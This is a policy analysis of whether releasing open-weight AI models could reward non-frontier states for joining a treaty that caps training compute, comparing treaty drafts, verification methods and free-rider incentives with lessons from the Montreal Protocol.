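# Open AI Models as an Inducement to Join a Treaty Capping Training Compute

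## What is offered, and what is asked in return

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Signatories would promise to stay under the limit and would let inspectors check that they do. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, would have to agree first. The agreement is meant to include all other countries too, though most have no developer anywhere near the most advanced level. One idea is to offer these non-frontier states capable models that they can download, run on their own machines and modify, in return for accepting the limit and the inspections. This follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

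*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters to win the signatures even of states that could not break the cap themselves. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. A country with no AI industry of its own can also host somebody else's data centre.

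For a country with few AI chips, the main loss from joining would be the option of building advanced models of its own one day. The MIRI draft would also require it to register its larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities, clear chip transfers in advance and restrict some kinds of research, but these duties would be a minor burden. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, expects most nations to refuse any binding regime that looks like an attempt by countries that already have the technology to keep others from getting it. He wants the same agreement to include both commitments on access and obligations on risk.

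Offering open models to states that join the treaty is a form of benefit sharing, which means deliberately widening international access to AI's economic and social benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that rich states and companies can share: the inputs to AI (chips, data, expertise), access to finished systems, or money. Open models are a form of access. Many of the reasons for benefit sharing are charitable, but the one that matters for a treaty is that a state might get access only if it complies with safety rules.

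### The cap

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model. Most training uses floating-point operations, a standard way for computers to do arithmetic with fractions and very large numbers, so people count it in FLOP, which is a quantity rather than a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it would do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in the MIRI draft, would take about 5,300 of these chips a week. Real runs take longer, because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

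The treaty forbids training a new model with more than a set amount of compute, called the cap. A sub-cap model is one trained with less than that amount.

The worry is about what a model can do, so Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, so a breach would be discovered only once the model existed. They limit training compute instead because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, it tracks capability reasonably well, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

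Training compute is still a rough proxy. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine what safety measures a model needs. A treaty cap relies more heavily on compute, because it forbids training above the threshold outright.

Capability can grow in three ways while the FLOP count stays low, the most obvious being better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that held for three years, a developer could do with one unit of compute what used to take 27, and an unchanged cap would allow much stronger models. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training.

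Another is post-training. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, which produces a general "base model". Post-training is any further training of that model, such as fine-tuning it on a specialised dataset, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and that post-training methods could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

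A developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". By imitating the teacher, the student gains much of its ability with little training compute. Unless the rules also count the compute used to train the teacher, the student's FLOP total leaves out much of the compute that produced its ability.

### What inspectors can observe

Verification means using inspections, chip tracking and monitoring to check that nobody trains above the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) breaks this into steps. Inspectors locate the AI chips, exclude facilities too small to matter, and check that the remaining facilities are not being used for a large training run.

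Chips are the easiest place to start, because so few companies make them. As MIRI's *Summary* of its draft points out, NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML makes. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are easier to find when many are in one place. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100 class (a standard NVIDIA AI chip) is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

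Once inside a data centre, inspectors count the chips, install cameras and ask how the chips have been used. The data centre can keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors can re-run a sample to check the register's accuracy. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the facility passes. Inspectors could also throttle the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but cannot train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart admit that most of the methods they survey need years of development, and that spreading training over many small sites would make verification harder. They think physical access can often make up for the missing technology.

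All of these methods are meant to detect hardware and large training runs. None of them would detect someone copying a finished model, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The MIRI draft depends on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if simply running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require more invasive measures than those proposed.

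### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but the term is usually inaccurate because most developers don't release their training data and training code. Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, is an exception because its weights, data and training methods are all public.

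Open-weight models appeal to governments because government engineers can adapt them to a local language or legal system. They can also run the models on government premises, so health records or tax files never leave the country and no foreign company can switch the models off.

That last attraction is also the danger, because the developer cannot switch the model off either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. After release, the developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what, and a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. Users can also strip out the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, then share the altered copy. The warning is somewhat more credible because one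 of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes its own open models and so has good reason to favour them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

Open models are free to download, but the hardware to run them can be expensive. China's Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, when several evaluations ranked the model third in the world. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, in a file of about 1.4 terabytes. It uses only a small share of those parameters for each word it produces, but all of them have to be held in fast memory, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the hardware at about 17 million yuan (some $2.4 million) and its power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*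 (字母榜, 2026), which assumes a more expensive chip, puts the chips alone at 25.6 million yuan. Smaller models cost much less to run, and the same article prices an eight-chip machine for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at 1.88 million yuan (around $270,000). *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026) notes that most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home in 2025 had one of its small distilled versions, which fit on a single desktop computer.

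A small business that just wants to use K3 can rent it online for a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. Owning the weights makes sense for a state that wants control or has a great many users.

The treaty would also restrict the hardware needed to run some of these models. The MIRI draft would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility, and it gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 gigabytes. K3's weights alone are larger than that, so a ministry that wanted to run K3 entirely in chip memory would have to do so under inspection. GLM-5.2 could run outside a monitored facility, since its eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total, just under the limit.

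### The nuclear bargain

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the treaty's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties, with or without nuclear weapons, and in Article IV the parties promise to share that technology. Stauffacher takes this exchange, known as the peaceful-uses bargain, as both a model for AI and a warning, because many in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly kept their side of it. He concludes that access to AI has to be "real, funded, and early".

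### Three meanings of "permitted"

A diplomat could promise that the treaty permits open models and mean any of three quite different things.

The offer could mean new models trained below the cap. Anyone may train and publish such models, perhaps after getting approval for the larger runs. In this case the treaty gives nobody anything new. It only leaves an existing freedom in place, and members and non-members alike can use the published models.

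The models on offer could be legacy models, which developers trained before the treaty took effect, possibly with more compute than the cap now allows. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their proposed cap as of mid-2025, many with open weights. They accept that no one can stop people from using these, but they think inspectors can stop large modifications. Their draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit on post-training, which applies to all models built before the agreement.

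The offer could also be a gift of a model that the parties build or choose for release under the treaty. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods, and cites Apertus as proof that this can be done. The parties could also publish the weights of an existing closed model. This might be the most generous option, but it is the riskiest because the model could be far stronger than any new model trained under the cap.

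A model's category depends on where the cap is set. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the MIRI draft, it is a legacy model that nobody may train again from scratch, but it would be an ordinary sub-cap model if the cap were ten times higher.

### Two tests

The first test is whether the offer changes a state's decision to join. To do that, it must give the state something it wouldn't have outside the treaty, and officials in Nairobi or Jakarta can already download K3 without signing anything. Dennis and colleagues raise the general problem that benefit sharing may be redundant if the benefits spread anyway. Other inducements have this problem to a lesser degree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, proposes an agreement that restricts non-participants' access to the most advanced chips. The parties can withhold chips from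 states outside the treaty, but it's much harder to see how they could withhold published weights.

The second test is whether released models stay weaker than those the treaty is meant to prevent. Inspections are supposed to assure everyone that nobody has a model stronger than the cap was meant to allow. A release can undermine that assurance if the model is already too strong, or if its new owners can make it too strong by post-training it on a few dozen chips that no inspector will find. The parties would therefore need a release ceiling, a level of compute or measured capability above which nobody may publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set warning levels more conservatively for open models than for closed ones, because there is no second chance after release. By the same reasoning, the ceiling may have to sit some way below the cap, although lowering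 it makes the offer less attractive to the states it is supposed to win over.

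## What treaty drafts and policy papers propose

The main treaty drafts and policy papers since 2023 contain all the parts of a bargain in which states accept a cap on training compute in exchange for open models, but none of them combines those parts. The most generous offer to non-frontier states comes from an author who doesn't ask anyone to stop training, and the proposals that would stop it offer those states very little.

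### The fullest offer

Stauffacher sets out the bargain most completely, in a paper that the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July 2026. He would apply binding rules only to AI systems that exceed a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and have shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He takes the idea from banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the global system, and left other banks to national regulators. They choose which banks fall under the common standards partly by size and partly by judgement, for instance about how entangled a bank is with others. Stauffacher would likewise combine size and judgement to identify AI systems.

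Stauffacher's threshold would trigger rules on loss of human control and on the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, but he doesn't propose to forbid training above it. A state with no developer near 10²⁶ FLOP would give up almost nothing by signing. Stauffacher argues that the rules would not meaningfully constrain any country's development.

In return, he wants rich countries to help others adapt open models to their own languages, legal systems, farming and health care. Countries that can't afford large computing facilities would share regional ones, as European physicists share CERN. Development banks and multilateral funds would pay to build and maintain open models as public goods. He also wants donors to finance energy, internet connections, computing and training together, because donated hardware is useless without power and engineers to run it.

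Stauffacher says that adapting open models would deliver most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. This is plausible, but he gives no figures. If he is wrong, open models are a poor substitute for the ability to build one's own.

Under Stauffacher's proposal, states would negotiate the risk rules and the access commitments as a single package in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Agreement on one would depend on agreement on the other, but Stauffacher has no plan to withhold open models from countries that don't sign. He praises these models because any country can use them.

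Stauffacher also notes that capable models are moving out of large data centres and onto local machines, which weakens the central points of control that any compute threshold relies on. His own offer would make this problem worse, because a ministry running an adapted open model on its own premises is part of the same trend. He treats the trend as a reason to negotiate quickly, and doesn't discuss whether it should limit what the funds pay for.

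### A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to all the data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility, and either side could refuse approval. A government would therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train even a modest national model. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week.

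Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's, and in it the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". None of the draft's fifteen articles contains a promise to share technology like the one in the NPT's Article IV. The article on testing specifies that parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

The benefit of membership would be access to AI chips. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and normally refuse sales to non-members. Non-members would also need its authorisation to buy other chips made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, including many used in ordinary electronics. They could still rent AI chips in member countries or use models over the internet,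 but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too if necessary.

The paper calls the right to own chips a positive incentive to join. Elsewhere it mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as other incentives, and economic sanctions if encouragement fails. A hypothetical timetable in an appendix has one line about pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without their own programmes.

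They can be brief about rewards because they don't expect to need many. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, partly through its influence and partly because governments will come to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. If they're right, offering open models would hardly matter. The offer would matter most if the United States and China were worried about superintelligence but other states were not.

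A sceptical government would also look at who controls the terms. The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could amend the treaty by its own consensus. Other parties could only make recommendations, though the council's members would pay for the regular budget. A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and then give up or disable its larger groups of chips. Any benefit delivered through chip sales or cloud services would depend on two foreign governments continuing to allow it. Downloaded weights don't depend on that permission, which favours open models as an inducement, but Scher and colleagues don't make this argument.

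### Models that already exist

The MIRI draft allows legacy open models to stay in use and relies on its post-training limit to keep them roughly as they are. It counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a developer could not continue an old model's original training for another 10²⁴ FLOP and call the result a new model.

This still leaves a lot of room for the adaptation Stauffacher wants. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, so each token takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A ministry could train it on 24 billion tokens of new text without approval, and on ten times as much with approval. For most of the neglected languages Stauffacher has in mind, 24 billion tokens is probably more text than exists in digital form. The limit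 would mainly stop large-scale reinforcement learning meant to make an old model generally more capable.

However, the draft's limit applies to each post-training run separately. A real treaty would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, which the draft lacks.

The exemption for legacy models also has no fixed cutoff date, and would cover every model in existence when the treaty took effect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially, but the treaty might take effect years later. Moonshot released the weights of K3 eleven months after that judgement. Every strong open model released before the treaty takes effect would make the permitted stock more useful to non-frontier states, and also more dangerous.

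Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, takes the opposite approach. His draft also sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but states would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of anything above it. The draft makes no exception for older models, so a university with DeepSeek-V3 on its servers would have to delete it.

Miotti's benefit clause, Article VII, is a single sentence in which the parties promise to work together in good faith so that potential benefits from safe AI are "distributed globally". It specifies no fund, amount or technology, and because the benefits are for the whole world, a state would not have to join to receive them.

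Miotti's thresholds would also fall over time, to keep pace with better methods. A lower threshold would not affect existing models under a treaty that bans only new training, but under his it could make a model illegal after a government had spent years building services on it. That would make open models hard to offer a developing country as a lasting benefit. His approach does address the second test, since it would be inconsistent to forbid a new model as too dangerous while letting everyone keep an old one that is just as strong. But it would be hard to enforce, because copies of a model are easy to hide.

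### What the level of the cap does to the offer

Stauffacher's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the cap in the MIRI draft. He does not propose it as a cap, but if a treaty used it as one, whether today's open models could have successors would depend on which of the two caps applied.

Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Those are three and five times the lower cap, but 3% and 5% of the higher one. Apertus's developers trained its larger version on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft would therefore have forbidden Switzerland to train Apertus, which Stauffacher presents as proof that a small country can supply a public good.

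K3's training compute is harder to estimate, but the same rule gives rough bounds. The rule counts only the parameters used for each token. If those were 2% of K3's 2.8 trillion, or 56 billion, training would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of Apertus's total, and 10²⁶ FLOP after about 300 trillion, twenty times that total. K3 is therefore almost certainly above the lower cap and probably below the higher one, unless Moonshot also used an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

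With a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, companies and governments could keep publishing better open models for some time. A benefit clause could promise a new model every year or two, with money to adapt it. With a cap at 10²⁴, the offer would consist mostly of older models, which non-frontier states could already download before the treaty, plus any new ones developers could train with less compute than DeepSeek-V3 took. But the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Negotiators who wanted to offer something new under a low cap could start with specialised models for such purposes.

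States that join would also give up more under a low cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which they priced at $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rates, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days and cost around $31 million. The building, electricity and engineers would add to this, but many middle-income countries could afford it. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in four months would take 10,000 H100s, at over $300 million. Most governments were never going to train above the higher cap, but many could start training above the lower one next year.

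American and Chinese companies could keep running closed models they had already trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while nobody else could train anything similar for as long as the treaty lasted, which Scher and colleagues think might be decades. A government in the Global South could reasonably see this as a repeat of the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Publishing the weights of one of those models would answer the complaint, but it is also the riskiest inducement the parties could offer.

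Scher and colleagues chose the low cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for safety. They expect models below it not to be dangerous with current methods, and the cap leaves some margin for better methods. Stauffacher relates his higher range to the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and a former American executive order (10²⁶ FLOP), and wants to cover only the very top of the frontier. His reasons may be sensible for deciding which developers need oversight, but they don't show that a model just below 10²⁶ FLOP would be safe to give to everyone, and he doesn't argue that it would be.

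Most other proposals fall between these two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than legislators have used. Robert Trager and co-authors suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10²³, and no one to train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The thresholds alone don't show how strict each proposal is, because crossing one may lead to an audit under one proposal and be prohibited under another.

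Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with a compute threshold set by national AI safety institutes. Developers could train above the threshold if they submitted to audits, but governments would pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. A non-frontier state could still hope to build an advanced model one day, so it would give up less than under an outright ban. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty may need incentives and consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising, but they include neither in their recommended provisions.

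### Benefits that members can lose

Several authors prefer rewards that the parties could withdraw. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes aimed especially at members in the Global South, and those members would take the lead in deciding what they wanted. His suggestions include subsidised use of advanced models, help tailoring them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local people, and cash.

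O'Keefe does not suggest offering open weights, and he gives a reason to be wary of them. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep what it had received, including chips and model weights. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but leave the agreement secure if the recipient breaks its word. A subsidised account on a company's servers easily meets the second condition, since the company can close it. But a government that has read the MIRI draft's rules on withdrawal might want the weights because an account can be closed. In O'Keefe's scheme, a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

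In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an international agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would use chips as the inducement by allowing large exports of the most advanced ones only to states that met the agency's standards. Belfield does not propose a fixed cap on training compute. Governments would assess large training runs in advance, and these runs might eventually need their approval.

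Belfield's case for chips as an inducement depends on how quickly they age. A state can't stay near the frontier by stockpiling chips, because better ones replace them within a few years, so it has to keep complying in order to keep buying. The same argument would apply to open models if the parties released a better one every year and could somehow restrict each release to members. Without that restriction, a state outside the treaty would get every update as well.

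Chips are a less attractive reward for a country that had no plans to buy many. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the most to lose from Belfield's agreement, and he expects them to resent it. O'Keefe's menu is a better fit for a poor country that wants a working health chatbot in its own language.

Whether China joins makes a large difference to these proposals. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open and notes that the agreement might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. Chinese companies already publish some of the strongest open models, so an alliance that excluded China could not control the supply. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making China one of the two leading members, but that requires China's agreement.

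Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Their paper discusses benefit sharing in general and doesn't propose a treaty or a threshold, but a reward that members can lose gives the giver this kind of leverage. A government that wants AI so that it can depend less on other countries may not value such a reward much.

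### Rules on publishing weights

None of the treaty proposals makes open models available only to members. They would deny outsiders chips, online services and, in O'Keefe's proposal, the weights of high-risk models.

None of these proposals sets a release ceiling below its cap, either. Miotti's comes closest to having a ceiling at all, because its ban on transferring and possessing models above 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out publishing one, but that ceiling is the same as the cap. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a model would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, which might include outside audits. One company could do most of this work for a closed model, but every school and clinic that ran a copy of an open model would have to show its own compliance. The rule might therefore discourage open models well below the cap, even though it doesn't mention them.

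O'Keefe and Belfield would use tests to decide which models may be released. O'Keefe would let each country set its own policy on models without dangerous capabilities, and wants clear rules on whether and how anyone may deploy models that have them. Members could extend their export controls to the weights of models known to pose a large risk. Belfield suggests that national regulators might authorise the release of potentially high-risk models only after independent tests. Either idea could become a capability-based ceiling on release, but neither author specifies what test result should keep a model's weights private.

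The MIRI draft has no article on publishing weights. Its technical body could test models trained under the cap and use the results to adjust the thresholds. Its articles on training would not stop a company from publishing the weights of a closed model trained before the treaty with far more compute than the cap allows, although the parties might argue that doing so would break their general promise not to advance towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China now on standards for open weights and for testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but they don't say what the standards should be.

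| Proposal | Compute threshold | What non-frontier states would get | What depends on membership | Rule on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher | Binding rules from 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP, with a capability test; no ban on training | Open models as public goods, help adapting them, shared regional computing | Nothing specified; risk rules and access negotiated together | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Ban above 10²⁴; post-training ban above 10²³; approval above 10²² | Access to chips and infrastructure for permitted uses | AI chips and chip-making equipment | None; legacy open models stay in use |
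| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴, including possession and use; regulation above 10²¹ | A good-faith promise to distribute benefits globally | Nothing specified | No transfer above 10²⁴ |
| O'Keefe (Chips for Peace) | None given | A choice of subsidised access, tailoring, computing capacity, training or cash | Advanced hardware and software | Possible export controls on high-risk weights |
| Belfield (Secure Chips Agreement) | No fixed cap; oversight of the largest runs | Advanced chips, skills and computing infrastructure | Large imports of advanced chips | Possible national approval after testing |
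| Scholefield and colleagues (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Audits above a level set by AI safety institutes; pause if the risk is unacceptable | No benefit clause | Nothing specified | None |
| Dennis and colleagues (options paper) | Not a treaty proposal | Resources, access to AI systems (including open models) or money | Possibly benefits tied to safety compliance | Not a treaty proposal |

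## Whether a model given to everyone can reward joining

States outside the treaty can download an open model too, so the release alone gives them no reason to join. Suppose a state gains 10 from the model and loses 2 by accepting the cap. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.) The state ends up with 8 if it joins and 10 if it stays out. A better model doesn't change the difference. If the model is worth 20, the state ends up with 18 by joining and 20 by staying out.

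Economists call this free riding. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett describes the same problem with protecting the climate and the ozone layer. All countries gain if all cooperate, but each gains even more if it leaves the work to the others. Nobody can force a country to join, so the treaty's terms have to make membership worthwhile. The safety a compute cap is meant to provide has this problem too, since a state outside the treaty also benefits if nobody trains a dangerous model.

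The result changes if members get something that outsiders don't. Let V be the value of the model, c the loss from accepting the cap, S the value of support that only members receive, and p the loss from any penalty for staying out, such as being denied access to AI chips. Joining yields V + S − c, and staying out yields V − p. V cancels out, so the state joins if S + p is greater than c.

The sponsors could also refuse to publish the model until enough states have joined. V then affects the decision again, because this state's signature might trigger the release. If the chance of that is q, the state gains by joining when qV + S + p is greater than c. With V = 10, c = 2 and no support or penalty, q has to be above 0.2.

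| Arrangement | Joining yields | Staying out yields |
|---|---|---|
| Open model only | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
| Open model worth twice as much | 20 − 2 = 18 | 20 |
| Members-only support worth 3 | 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 | 10 |
| Penalty of 3 for staying out | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Release depends on signatures (50% chance without this state, 75% with it) | 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 | 5 |

Support and penalties have the same effect on a state's decision to join, but not on its welfare. The state ends up with 11 if it joins with support of 3, but with 8 if it joins to avoid a penalty of 3, which is less than the 10 it would have had if the model had been released and nobody had proposed a treaty. Dennis and colleagues give an example of this kind of deal, in which powerful states restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for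 concessions.

### What the cap costs a state that would never reach it

For a country with hardly any AI chips, registration and inspections add almost nothing to c. If the country also has no plans for an AI industry, a small reward would be enough, and the reward wouldn't have to be an AI model.

Otherwise, most of c is the lost option of building an advanced model later. The option's value is roughly the chance that the state would ever use it multiplied by what it would then be worth. A 2% chance of a programme worth 50 adds 1 to c. A government that hopes to have its own AI industry in fifteen years would use higher numbers.

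How much a state gives up by joining also depends on how long the cap lasts and how easily the state can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. A state would give up less on these terms than under the MIRI draft, which requires a year's notice, but an easy exit also makes its promise less valuable to the other members.

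A few non-frontier states have a much higher c. A country with money, cheap electricity and plenty of chips could earn a lot by hosting companies that want to avoid the cap. Finke's main withdrawal scenario involves a similar country, which starts far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. These states' membership matters more to the treaty than that of most others, but a free model is unlikely to persuade them to join.

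Negotiators could try to lower c instead of raising the reward. Sheeran notes in *Side Payments or Exemptions* that climate treaties have mostly exempted developing countries from compulsory cuts, and examines paying them to take part instead, since exemptions can make a treaty less efficient. Exemptions from a compute cap would be more dangerous, because a single exempt country could host a training run above the cap. The treaty could excuse small states from some of the paperwork, but it would still have to cap their training compute.

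### Waiting for enough signatures

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which means they take effect only after a set number of states have joined. A similar clause could govern the release of a model. How well it works depends on q, which shrinks quickly as the number of states grows.

If the release needs six signatures from a group of eleven states, one state's signature decides the matter when exactly five of the other ten join. This happens about 25% of the time if each of the ten is as likely to join as not. With 100 other states and a threshold of 51, the chance falls to about 8%. The model then contributes 0.8 to the state's decision, and the state needs more than 1.2 from support and penalties to make up the difference.

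Requiring every listed state to sign before the model is released works well when the list is short. If ten other states are each 95% likely to join, there is about a 60% chance that a state's own signature will decide whether the release happens. With 100 others, the chance is under 1%, and any one government can block the release. The requirement therefore suits a treaty among perhaps a dozen countries that have many chips or could soon buy them.

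If the threshold is too low, a state can expect the others to reach it without that state joining. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, Barrett (2002) criticises the 1997 Kyoto Protocol for giving countries poor incentives to join and comply, partly because its threshold was so low.

The sponsors must also be willing to withhold the model, and it is hard to believe they would be. If 49 of the required 50 states sign, the sponsors could please all 49 by publishing anyway, with almost no downside for themselves. A hesitant government can foresee this. V must also count only what the release adds to existing free models. If a state already has a free model worth 8 and the new one is worth 10, the release adds only 2, and a one-in-four chance of triggering it is worth 0.5.

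### How the ozone treaty kept benefits for members

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, many people consider the Protocol a success and credit it with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. A healthier ozone layer protects people in every country, so the negotiators faced the same free-rider problem as the sponsors of an open model.

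Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs that developing members faced in switching to substitutes. They used these measures, rather than the ozone layer itself, to induce countries to join. In the example, the trade ban corresponds to p and the fund to S. China and India joined only after the other parties had agreed to create the fund. The treaty also had a minimum-participation clause, which required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

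Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, explains how a trade ban and a minimum-participation clause can work together. A ban does little harm to an outsider when only a few countries belong, because the outsider can trade with everyone else, but it closes off most of the outsider's market when most countries belong. The clause helps governments coordinate on broad membership. Barrett finds that a credible threat of a ban can then sustain full cooperation without anyone restricting trade.

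Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on national interest, arguing that the United States accepted Montreal and rejected Kyoto because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different countries. The United States thought the ozone treaty was worth its cost, while China and India wanted the money before they joined. Similarly, the United States and China would have to want a compute cap for their own reasons, and inducements would be for states that didn't.

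*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) offers some statistical support for using trade, finding that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of amendments to the Protocol.

But penalties work only if members are willing to impose them. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with outsiders. The threat could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed. In some cases an embargo would have held the agreement together, but the threat to use it wasn't credible. Payments between members could sometimes make it credible.

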